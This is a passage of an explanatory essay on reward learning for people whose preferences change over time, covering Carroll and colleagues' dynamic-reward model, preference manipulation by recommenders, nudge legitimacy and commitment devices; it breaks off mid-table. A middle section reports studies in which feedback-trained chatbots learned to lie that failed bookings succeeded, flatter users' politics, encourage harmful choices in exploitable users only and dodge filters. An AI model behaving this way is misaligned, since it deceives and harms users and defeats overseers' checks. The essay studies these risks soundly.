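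The unanimity rule gives no verdict when the selves disagree. It doesn't settle whether Maya should move, because her past and future selves favor the move and her present self opposes it. It also gives no verdict on the study sessions she plans and then drops, which are the ones she most needs help with. O'Donoghue and Rabin rejected unanimity tests of this kind because a single self can block a conclusion that nearly all the others share.

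Bernheim and Rangel leave fewer cases undecided by allowing an analyst to discard choices that people made without properly understanding their options. Mitrouchev and Buonomo go further and describe the approach as counting only the "fully rational" self. Either way, someone has to decide what disqualifies a choice. If tiredness does, Tuesday's choice is discarded and Maya should study, as under the long-run criterion. If only factual mistakes do, the disagreement usually remains.

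Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question the project of removing errors to reveal what people truly want. They argue that economists who do this imagine an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, hidden beneath the biases. Mitrouchev and Buonomo point out that nobody has yet given a convincing account of this agent's psychology. It isn't clear whether any mental process produces its preferences or whether economists assume them.

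This is a serious problem for reward learning. If Maya would have no settled ranking even without tiredness and temptation, a system that corrected for tiredness and temptation would be estimating something that doesn't exist. But the criticism doesn't rule out every correction. Someone who buys a television because they wrongly believe it has 8K resolution has made a mistake, whether or not they have an inner rational agent.

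Sugden would instead give people opportunities to get what they want, even if their wants are inconsistent, and treat them as responsible for their own past and future actions. For the move, an assistant could find out what each option involves and leave the decision to Maya. It would try to estimate the range of things she might want instead of the single best one. This is harder for a recommender, which has to put something at the top of the screen. It could let Maya choose how to order the list, but the list would still need a default order.

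### Does it matter whether she is the same person?

Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that economists are asking these questions in the wrong order. Before deciding which self has authority, they should establish what makes someone the same individual over time. In their example, John first prefers an academic career to traveling the world, then changes his mind and wants to leave. They consider four views of what connects the earlier John to the later one:

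- **Psychological relations**, such as memories and preferences. If having rational preferences is part of what connects the two, leaving could be a mistake.
- **Physical continuity.** This has no obvious implications for his welfare.
- **A life story** that he can tell about himself. The career could have been better for him then, and travel could be better for him now.
- **Social relations**, such as norms and habits. The answer depends on the social setting that shaped him.

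Mitrouchev and Buonomo find problems with all four views and no consensus among philosophers. If economists had to settle identity before judging welfare, they could say very little about what would be good for Maya. But her future self's interests would still matter even if that self were someone else. Pettigrew imagines a group of captives who take turns making decisions for everyone. Whoever is deciding has an obligation to consider the others, although they are clearly different people. Settling identity also wouldn't settle which self should have the most say, and Mitrouchev and Buonomo acknowledge that they don't explain which option is best for John.

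Identity matters more for arguments that apply only within one life. If the older Maya is a different person, she can't compensate the younger one for a sacrifice, and Brink's reply fails. The younger Maya's concern for the older one would then be closer to generosity than to prudence.

### Do abandoned wishes still count?

Whether Maya should move may depend on how much weight her past self gets. If her present and future selves share the remaining weight equally, her past self needs only one thirteenth of the total, about 8%, to make going the better choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt, however, thought it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago.

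Many old wishes lapse without injustice to the past self. Parfit points out that people hold some desires only on the condition that they still have them later. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still want to then. Maya may have wanted to live by the sea only because she expected to enjoy it. If so, her past self's 6 no longer counts. Most of the choices in her viewing record are probably like this, since even when she liked crime series, she didn't want to keep watching them if she stopped liking them.

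Other wishes do not depend on the person continuing to have them. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice, and paying into a fund for it, before losing interest. During those years, he would have said he wanted the city saved even if he later stopped caring. Someone who gives equal weight to desires at all times may have to conclude that he should keep paying, though he will never want to again. They could answer that he changed his mind about what is worth wanting, so his old desire no longer counts. But by the same reasoning, people could ignore future desires that rest on values they now reject, which conflicts with treating all times equally.

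Krister Bykvist has a stricter view. As Viganò describes it, a past preference about the present counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. This explains why the philosopher R. M. Hare, who wanted to drive trains as a small boy, had no reason to give up classics for the railways. It also means an old wish can never overrule a present one, so Maya should ignore her past self's 6. Dale Dorsey argues, by contrast, that people can benefit their past selves, and that the usual accounts of prudence cannot easily accommodate this.

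Pettigrew argues that a person who has justly benefited from an earlier self's sacrifices owes that self's preferences some weight, and more if the sacrifices were large. In his example, Blandine spent years studying and practicing instruments so that she could play in a band and support herself. Then she lost interest in music and wanted to study physics, and her earlier efforts at school helped her get a university place.

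Robert Nozick objected to similar principles about what people owe each other, arguing that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can exist even if nobody has the right to enforce it. That reply suits an assistant well, because the assistant could remind Maya of what she once gave up without making her decision for her.

Under Pettigrew's definition, however, Maya made a sacrifice if she saved money so that she would be free to choose later. If she saved it to get her later self to move, she made an investment and is owed nothing. Oddly, the past self who cared most about living by the sea would then have the weaker claim. Pettigrew draws this distinction to prevent moral blackmail, in which people do favors to create obligations. That makes sense between two people, but it seems harsh toward a younger Maya who was only saving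 for something she wanted.

To apply any of these views, a reward learner would need to know whether the old wish was conditional, what Maya gave up for it and whether she still benefits. Her bank records might show that she saved, but not why. Old conversations with an assistant could help if she explained her reasons in them. Even then, nobody could measure her past self's claim precisely enough to say whether it deserves 5% or 10% of the weight, and that difference changes the answer for this move.

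## What if the system changes the preferences it is learning?

Choosing weights for Maya's selves settles what a system should do only if its actions don't affect which selves come to exist. But a recommender can affect what she comes to want. If her app shows her mostly crime series all autumn, she may still love them in December, and her December self will then approve of the app's choices.

The comparison with voting breaks down when the app can influence the votes. Suppose the app gives each month's Maya one vote on what should fill her feed. Without the app's influence, she would prefer crime series from January to July and documentaries from August, so crime would win by seven votes to five. If documentaries are cheaper to license, the company could promote them heavily from March. If her taste then changes in March instead of August, documentaries win by ten votes to two. Every vote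 is sincere and the app counts them all correctly, but its promotion helped change five of them.

The 2026 position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns of this kind of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that influence, meaning a change in preferences that the system causes, can be rewarded even when the developer wants only to satisfy the user.

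### A decision process with changing rewards

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, s;
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ (theta), which cover anything that affects how they judge events, including beliefs and moods as well as tastes;
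- the system's actions, a;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next s and θ, given the current ones and the action;
- a reward function for each θ.

The same event can now have several rewards, depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. A developer could include θ in the state and write a single reward function, but would still have to decide which self's judgment that function should follow.

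In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original views. His two selves judge the system's actions as follows:

| Who judges | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

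Suppose the system adds up rewards as Bob judges them at each moment. If it always leaves him alone, it gets 10 per step. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it gets −100 at the first step, while he still hates them, and 100 at every later step.

| Number of steps | Total if it leaves him alone | Total if it converts him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

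From three steps on, converting Bob is the best policy, even though nobody told the system to change his views. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize total clicks has roughly the same objective, because each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment.

The −100 may be too mild to reflect how much Bob would hate to be converted. To protect himself, he would need to go below −170 over three steps and below −8,900 over 100 steps. But the converted Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and the two selves could keep escalating forever. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

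Adding up rewards in this way can even override a preference that every self shares. In another of the paper's examples, the original self assigns a reward of 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the changed self assigns 25 and 20 respectively. Both selves prefer to be left alone. Over two steps, leaving the person alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, but influencing them once and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25.

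One defense of the second policy is that the person ends up much happier. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but would respect what the selves agree on. Pettigrew's example of the two desserts supports the defense, since the diner was better off with a dessert worth 8 even though they wished it were a different one. But the defense works only if one self's 25 and the other's 5 are on the same scale, and reward learning gives little assurance that they are.

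### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each is a different answer to the question of which self should judge each step.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Why it seems right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of all steps, each judged by the person at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | It pays to create selves who give high scores |
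| Final reward | The sum of all steps, judged by the person at the end | People understand events better in hindsight | Earlier selves have no say, so it pays to convert Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The sum of all steps, judged by the person at the start | The system can't gain by changing a judge who is already fixed | It can lock people into old views, or change them as a means to an old goal |
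| Natural-shift reward | The sum of all steps, each judged by the selves the person would probably have had by then without the system | People can grow, but the system can't choose how | It gives up on helping people grow in better ways, and those selves may still favor harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have without the system | It rules out influence directly | It also rules out welcome influence, and may leave little but inaction |
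| Myopic reward | The current step alone, judged by the current person | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The sum of all steps, judged by one chosen self, such as a better-informed one | Some selves are better judges than others | Somebody has to choose the self, and the system may still move the person away from it |
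| Pareto with unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | No single sum: it takes the policies that every possible self ranks at least as high as inaction, then picks one that can't be improved for one self without costing another | No self is worse off because the system exists | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last objective applies the unanimity standard from the previous section to everything the system does over time.

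Existing methods don't fit these rows neatly. RLHF resembles final reward if each word a chatbot writes counts as a step, because annotators judge the reply after reading it. If a whole reply counts as one step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward.

Under initial reward, a system always serves the preferences Maya had on the first day, so changing her later preferences can't raise its score directly. An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows why this isn't enough to make the system safe. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life and rate each step of it −10.

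A system that maximizes reward as Derek judged it at the start will push him into poetry and keep him there. After 50 steps as a poet, he will have experienced a total reward of −500, none of which counts toward the system's objective. The change in his preferences doesn't help the system meet that objective. It happens only because living as a poet, which he originally wanted, makes him stop wanting it.

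Most of the other objectives do no better here. A natural-shift objective also makes Derek a poet, because without the system he would have stayed ambitious. Under the final-reward objective, the best policy encourages him at every step except the last, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the years he spent writing.

Real-time reward leaves Derek alone, although it converts Bob. Initial reward protects Bob but makes Derek miserable. It protects Bob only if the developer learned his preferences before he became a conspiracy theorist, since otherwise it keeps him one. Retraining the reward model every month might not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more of the same each time. (Not everyone will agree that the assistant wrongs Derek. He did say that the ambition mattered more to him than happiness, and Carroll and colleagues accept that readers may object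 to their verdicts.)

ParetoUD avoids both outcomes by having the system do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the rule is trivial because inaction always passes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD then requires the system to encourage one of the two careers, but it doesn't determine which, so the system still chooses who Taylor becomes.

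The rule is also very cautious because it gives a veto to every self the person could become, including ones who may never exist. Suppose Bob asks for help learning to check sources. The conspiracy theorist he might have become would prefer that Bob not learn this, so the rule forbids the help.

### Short and long horizons

Another idea is to limit the system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward. With a horizon of one or two steps, a system that maximizes real-time reward has no reason to convert Bob.

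Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons are risky in a broad class of cases. They consider a person with two possible selves and a change that can't be undone, in a world without chance events. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, then the change yields more total real-time reward once the horizon is long enough, because the higher average eventually makes up for any initial loss.

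Short horizons have the opposite problem, because they leave out later harms. Clickbait, the standard example, gets a click now but makes people trust their recommendations less afterwards. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose it every time, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

There also isn't always one threshold to stay below or above. In one constructed case, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influencing them gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by one at each step after that.

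| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a developer who tested the system at 5 and 20 would see no problem. A real app can also influence users in many ways, each with its own range of horizons, so lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could make it worthwhile to instill addictive habits.

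It can be hard even to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose Maya's app always recommends the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the rest of the session. The app chooses only one video at a time, but the prediction depends on what it will show her next, and the company retrains the predictor on data from the app's latest version. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated rounds of recommending and retraining lead to the same policy as planning over the whole session.

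### Do trained systems learn to do this?

These examples show that influence can be the best policy, which doesn't mean that training will find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with small language models, mainly one with eight billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. They repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in four kinds of conversation:

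- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, talked to a therapy chatbot. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so many more of them went ahead.
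- Users asked political questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy, so the researchers made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background details and encourage only them.

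This kind of targeting is easy to miss. If a chatbot behaved badly with 2% of its users, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't help either. In the 2% case, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples improved scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations was more effective, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

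Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is only weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

This is good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to exploit people who reward the wrong things. It is much weaker evidence that such training can teach a model to change what people want. In the second and third tasks the chatbot learned to sway a user's decision, but the conversations lasted only two turns, too short to show a lasting change in taste. The models are also old and small by the standards of 2026, and no real people took part.

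The later studies by Liang and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, described above, did involve real people. They suggest that training on immediate ratings can reward misleading replies, but neither tested whether such training teaches a system to change what people want.

The evidence on recommenders is more indirect. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the mix of posts people saw altered the emotions they expressed. It also cites a trial in which people who left Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarized. These experiments show that platforms can affect people, but not that a recommender learned to do so because it raised engagement. Researchers have found in simulations that recommenders can have an incentive to do this, but in 2024 Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether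 real recommenders had discovered harmful long-term strategies.

People can also resist a system's influence, which makes their preferences harder to infer from their choices. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from drifting, and cites surveys in which people report choosing what to watch strategically. If Maya skips a crime episode she would enjoy because she doesn't want the app to turn her into someone who watches nothing else, a standard reward model will treat the skip as a sign that she dislikes crime series.

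### Which influence is legitimate?

Some systems are meant to influence their users. People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Diana, who is scrolling on her couch, too tired to exercise. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100.

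These numbers are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any formula that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat them the same. Treating them differently requires information the model omits, such as how the system changes the person or what the person thinks about being changed.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that preference models in general tend to treat every change of preference as equally valid, because they don't represent the reasons that could justify one change and not another. Suppose Maya gives up on accounting either after a documentary accurately describes the working hours, or after the app has filled her evenings so completely that she has fallen too far behind. Her reward for studying may fall by the same amount in both cases.

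*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes and may ignore others, and that developers need to know what caused a change before they choose a method. They could give recent feedback more weight if the change is legitimate, or train the model to tolerate noise if the person's answers are merely unstable. Neither method works for a change that the system produced by misleading someone, because the change lasts too long to count as noise, and giving recent feedback more weight would reward the system for misleading them.

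Another approach is to ask the person. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, which steers people's choices without removing any options, is legitimate if it leaves them better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, spells this out by asking whether the person would be glad of the nudge afterwards if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. The question has to cover the nudge as well as the choice, because Maya may be glad she studied but resent having been steered into it.

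L. A. Paul and Sunstein pointed out that the test fails when a nudge changes a person's values, because the converted Bob would be glad of what the system did. An obvious fix is to ask Bob both before and after the nudge, so that the original Bob can object. Pettigrew argues that this is not enough, using two versions of a decision about whether to adopt a child. Each pair of numbers shows how highly the person values a child-free life and life as a parent.

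| | Before adopting: child-free / parent | After adopting: child-free / parent | Combined score beforehand: child-free / parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 / 8 | 4 / 128 | 12 / 38 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 / 128 | 8 / 12 | 120 / 99 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge toward adoption passes the repaired test, even though it takes them from a life they would have valued at 120 to one they value at 12. The happy parent at first prefers to stay child-free, so the nudge fails the test, although it would lead to a life they value at 128.

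Pettigrew's solution keeps the before-and-after test but replaces the person's values at each moment with a weighted average of all their selves' values. In the last column, the present self has three times the weight of the future one. For the happy parent, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. It has the higher score both before and afterwards, so the nudge is legitimate. For the unhappy parent, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for a child-free life that leaves their values unchanged, so the nudge is not legitimate.

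Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalization of Pettigrew's test, but they note that Pettigrew uses these averages. The averages change the result for the unhappy parent. Both selves prefer parenthood, so an assistant following ParetoUD would encourage adoption, which Pettigrew's test forbids.

Averaging has its own weakness, because a possible future self with extreme enough values can raise the average enough to justify creating that self. With the same weights, a step of conspiracy theories scores ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50 for the original Bob, and being left alone scores 10, so the test rejects the step. If the converted Bob were a fanatic who rated the content 1,000, the step would score 175 and the test would allow it. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent, and little to selves they don't recognize as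 themselves. Bob may need both exceptions, but a system that gains from converting him shouldn't decide whether they apply.

Applying the test also requires knowing the weights, which many people have never chosen. When they haven't, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would have chosen weights that favor it. Otherwise, a powerful institution would be shaping people's goals for them. Pettigrew is writing about governments but extends the worry to any actor with great power over someone's life, and an assistant that plans a person's weeks might be such an actor.

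Similar caution applies to present bias. If Maya has thought about it and believes it is rational to care much less about next year, Pettigrew would almost always have the system accept her view of what is rational instead of its own.

Because the test is hypothetical, somebody has to answer it on the person's behalf. Williams and colleagues give a reason not to leave this to the system. When they let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always cited vulnerable users' well-being as the justification for encouraging them.

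*Constructive Alignment* proposes instead to let a system pursue a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change that person. Two of these limits are inner coherence, which restricts conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper commitments, and reflective endorsement, which restricts how far the person would reject the whole course of events at the end. A system could satisfy both by changing the wrong thing. Maya's app could end the conflict between videos and studying by talking her out of the certificate, and a successful conversion would win Bob's endorsement. The proposal therefore also needs its limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, which do the most to prevent these two outcomes.

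Carroll and colleagues suggest a further addition, which is to let people judge the changes themselves. Their model records how much Bob likes each action but has no place for a statement such as "I don't mind changing my views, but only because of good evidence". Diana could likewise say in advance that she wants her trainer to push her when she is tired. (How binding such a request should be, as when someone asks an assistant to refuse later orders for fast food, is the subject of the next section.)

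### Influence compared with what?

Several of these proposals, including natural-shift reward, constrained reward and ParetoUD, compare the person with how they would have been without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence against the same baseline, so a system influences someone if the probabilities of their future selves differ from what they would have been had it done nothing.

It isn't clear what inaction means for a recommender, because the app has to show something. Researchers have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform. The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose Maya has a 50% chance of preferring crime series next year if she keeps her current app, 40% with random recommendations, and 60% without the app, because her friends all watch them. The app raises that chance compared with random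 recommendations but lowers it compared with no app. Carroll and colleagues face the same problem in their clickbait example, where they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

Inaction is easier to define for an assistant, which can stay silent, but silence also affects a person who has come to rely on the assistant. If Maya's assistant stopped mentioning her study plans after a year of weekly reminders, she might well lose interest in the certificate.

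A company can estimate some of these effects by randomly giving a group of users a different feed and comparing how the two groups change. The result is a group average, so the company still can't tell how Maya would have turned out with a different feed. A fair starting point also gets harder to find after several years. If the company measures each year's influence from her preferences that January, it treats everything the app did to her before then as natural.

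Even a good baseline would measure only how much the system changed someone, not whether the change was good for them. Advertisers, friends and television schedules would have shaped Maya's tastes without the app, and they might have served her worse. A strict limit on distance from the baseline would stop an app from making her a compulsive viewer, but it would also stop a tutor from helping her develop a love of mathematics, even if she had asked for that help.

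## Should an assistant hold people to their earlier instructions?

People who expect to be tempted can give their assistant instructions in advance. Carroll and colleagues begin with an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

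Alice made the rule for this kind of request. It applies only when she asks for unhealthy food, so it would have no effect if any such request cancelled it. She also had a good reason for the rule, and she still has her health problems when she is hungry.

On the other hand, it is Alice's dinner, and she may have learned something since, such as a new test result. If earlier instructions always took priority, she could never withdraw one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. Its developer learns Charlie's preferences at the start, when he approves of some unhealthy thought patterns, and trains the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over many conversations. The chatbot may then keep encouraging the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

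Always obeying the latest instruction is risky too, because the assistant may have helped cause it. In the rest of Alice's story, the developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up happy with her fast food, though her earlier self would be horrified. Her new request deserves less weight if the assistant talked her into it.

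### Whose autonomy?

Both sides can appeal to Alice's autonomy, meaning her control over her own life. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, explains why this doesn't settle the disagreement. In his example, someone at 1:00 would most like to spend five minutes on social media, and would rather not log on at all than spend thirty. But they know that after five minutes they will want to stay for thirty. At 12:59, they can install an app that will log them off at 1:05.

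Many philosophers think that removing an option reduces a person's autonomy, especially if the person would have chosen it. If autonomy belongs to each self, the app takes some away from the self at 1:05. If it belongs to the whole person, that person may still be autonomous, because they have directed their life in a way they will largely endorse. Even if selves and whole persons each have their own kind of autonomy, we would still have to decide which matters more when they conflict. Pettigrew adds that a self can last for years. If Alice has changed her mind permanently, she could spend decades under a rule made by an earlier self she no longer resembles.

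Many theories count a preference as autonomous if the person would endorse it on reflection, but people's endorsements change too. If we ask people while they have the preference, an addict may count as autonomous. If we ask them beforehand, many new parents won't count as autonomous, because they didn't yet endorse the priorities that parenthood would give them. Pettigrew describes these problems without offering solutions.

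Pettigrew suggests why people's sympathies differ between cases. They tend to side with the earlier self about social media, perhaps because the new preference is brief and disappears once the person logs off. They are less inclined to side with the earlier self about adopting a child, where the change is lasting and profound. By this standard, whether Alice's rule should hold tonight depends on whether she will agree with it again tomorrow.

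### Lapse or change of mind?

The assistant doesn't know what Alice will think tomorrow, and it often can't tell from her past choices whether she was weak, had a new taste or had learned something new. The way she asks may be more informative. If she says "just tonight", she is asking for an exception and still accepts the rule. If she asks on a Sunday morning to end the rule, when she isn't ordering anything, temptation is an unlikely explanation. But if she has dropped the rule at ten at night three times and restored it each morning, a fourth request at ten is probably another lapse.

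The assistant could also ask again later. Suppose that four in five of Alice's late-night requests to end the rule are lapses, and that the next morning she confirms 90% of the requests where she has changed her mind and 10% of the lapses. If she confirms a request, the chance that she has changed her mind rises from 20% to 69%. A second confirmation a week later would raise it to 95% if the two answers were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since someone too embarrassed to admit a lapse once may not admit it the next time either.

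### What commitments reveal

People who restrict their own choices may do so because they want those limits to hold. Sophisticated people, who foresee their own lapses, may even pay to prevent them. Participants in the phone experiment, for example, were willing to pay to keep their app limits.

But accepting a commitment isn't always a sign of foresight. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) ran a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. They offered contracts that penalized people for missing a target and paid nothing extra for meeting it. Many people accepted contracts to go to the gym more, and exercised significantly more as a result. Yet about half of those people also accepted contracts to go less.

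Present bias might explain one of these choices, but it can hardly explain both. People who accepted contracts were also not much more time inconsistent than others, and didn't think they were much more so. When the researchers made people more aware of time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, perhaps because some people realized that they would fail and have to pay the penalty. Carrera and colleagues conclude that people accept the contracts partly because of mistaken beliefs and noise in how they value them.

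To see how much noise could matter, suppose that 20% of people accept any contract they are offered, and another 20% accept only the contract to exercise more, because they want the push. Then 40% accept the contract to exercise more, and half of them also accept the opposite contract, as in the experiment. A developer who assumed that everyone who accepted the contract to exercise more had deliberately chosen to be held to it would be wrong about half of them.

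Alice's rule is probably better evidence than this, because nobody offered it to her and she gave a reason for it. But even a sincere commitment can be badly designed. *When Commitment Fails* reports a trial in which low-income people could open a savings account with regular installments, choosing their own plan and penalty for missing payments. The accounts increased bank savings substantially on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, perhaps because they chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

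Suppose a fast-food meal gives Alice 6 units of pleasure tonight and does 8 units of harm later, and her beta is 0.7. In advance, the meal is worth 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4, so she wants to avoid it. On the night, it is worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, so only an immediate penalty above 0.4 would stop her. If she believes her beta is 0.75, she expects the meal to be worth zero on the night and may think a penalty of 0.2 is enough. She then orders the meal and incurs the penalty, and her long-run loss grows from 2 to 2.2.

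Alice's commitment shows that she wanted to eat less fast food, but not that the penalty was a good way to do it. Carrera and colleagues estimate that their contracts left people worse off on balance, and that paying people for each gym visit would have produced the same average increase in exercise more efficiently. An assistant that accepts Alice's goal could likewise try something gentler than refusing, such as suggesting a healthier dinner she likes before she gets hungry.

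### Steering a recommender by refusing

A recommender often has no place to enter a rule like Alice's, so people have to teach it through what they watch and skip. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a person must look for this teaching to be worth the effort. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to start watching, and system 1 determines for how long. The app is designed to maximize viewing time. It has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves and updates its estimate of Maya's type after each recommendation.

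Suppose crime series hold everyone's attention longer than documentaries, but a crime episode is worth 6 to Maya and a documentary is worth 8. If she watches everything, the app keeps showing her crime. If she refuses the first episode, she gets nothing that time, but her refusal shows that she isn't a crime fan, and the app switches to documentaries. Over N recommendations, refusing once gives her 8(N − 1) and accepting everything gives her 6N, so refusing is better only if N is more than 4.

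Shirali's general result for users whom the app doesn't already cater to has the same form. If γ is the person's discount factor from one recommendation to the next, they look about 1/(1 − γ) recommendations ahead. They will refuse tempting content only if this horizon is longer than

value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting one)

If crime episodes were worth 7.5 to Maya, she would need to look more than 16 recommendations ahead to have a reason to refuse them. People who look less far ahead accept everything, so the app never learns to serve them better. If enough users with similar tastes refuse the tempting content, the app offers documentaries from the start, and Maya no longer has to give anything up to teach it.

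The horizon is shorter if the app has a button for showing disinterest, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Maya can press the button to reveal her type and still watch some crime. But she has to turn down enough of it that showing it to users like her no longer increases viewing time. If a crime episode holds her attention twice as long as a documentary, she can accept just under half of them. In the formula, the top line falls by ℓ × (value of the tempting item) − c, where ℓ is how long the better item holds her relative to the tempting one and c is the cost of pressing the button. With c = 0.5:

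| Value of a crime episode | How long it holds her, relative to a documentary | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Twice as long | 4 | 2.75 |
| 7.5 | Twice as long | 16 | 9.5 |
| 6 | Ten times as long | 4 | 3.95 |

The button helps least with the most gripping content, because the app still optimizes for viewing time and Maya has to refuse more than nine in ten episodes.

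Shirali's results are purely theoretical. They assume that people know what each item is worth to them and that system 2 fully controls whether they start watching. The second assumption fits Alice poorly, since she would have little need for her rule if she could reliably refuse crime series at ten at night.

### Steering it in words

*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets people tell a recommender what they want in plain language. A request can be for one evening or permanent, such as "Never recommend me war movies", and it can have conditions, such as no political content after 8pm. Conditions matter because people want different things at different times. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working, because a favorite singer would distract them, but wants to hear the singer later while relaxing.

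During training, a language model judges how well various films fit various requests, and smaller models learn to imitate its judgments. The finished recommender then needs only one language-model computation per request, instead of one per film. In the basic version, each film's score is

engagement score + w × how well it fits the request

The weight w determines how binding a request is. Suppose Maya has asked for no crime series on weeknights. A crime episode has an engagement score of 0.9 and a fit with her request of 0, while a documentary has an engagement score of 0.4 and a fit of 1. The documentary comes first only if w is above 0.5, so with a lower weight the app could put the crime episode at the top despite her request. The paper also mentions filtering out items that fit a request poorly, which would let people rule something out completely.

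The researchers tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with genre and decade filters, and another eight with the filters plus written requests. They rated the version with requests higher for control (5.4 against 4.4 out of 7), ease of expressing preferences (6.2 against 3.2) and satisfaction with the recommendations (5.7 against 4.9). They marked 16% of its films as interesting, compared with 14% for filters alone, but chance could explain that difference. The weight on requests was 0.995, so past engagement had almost no effect on the ranking.

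This is encouraging evidence that people like being able to say what they want. But the study was small, and participants judged the results a few minutes after making their requests, so it can't show whether people would still welcome a standing request weeks later, when they are tempted to break it. Plain language saves Maya from having to teach the app by refusing what it offers, but she can also use it to ask for "more crime series" at ten at night.

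### Questions, delays and duties

An assistant or recommender could handle such a conflict in several ways:

| Design | When Alice asks for fast food | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
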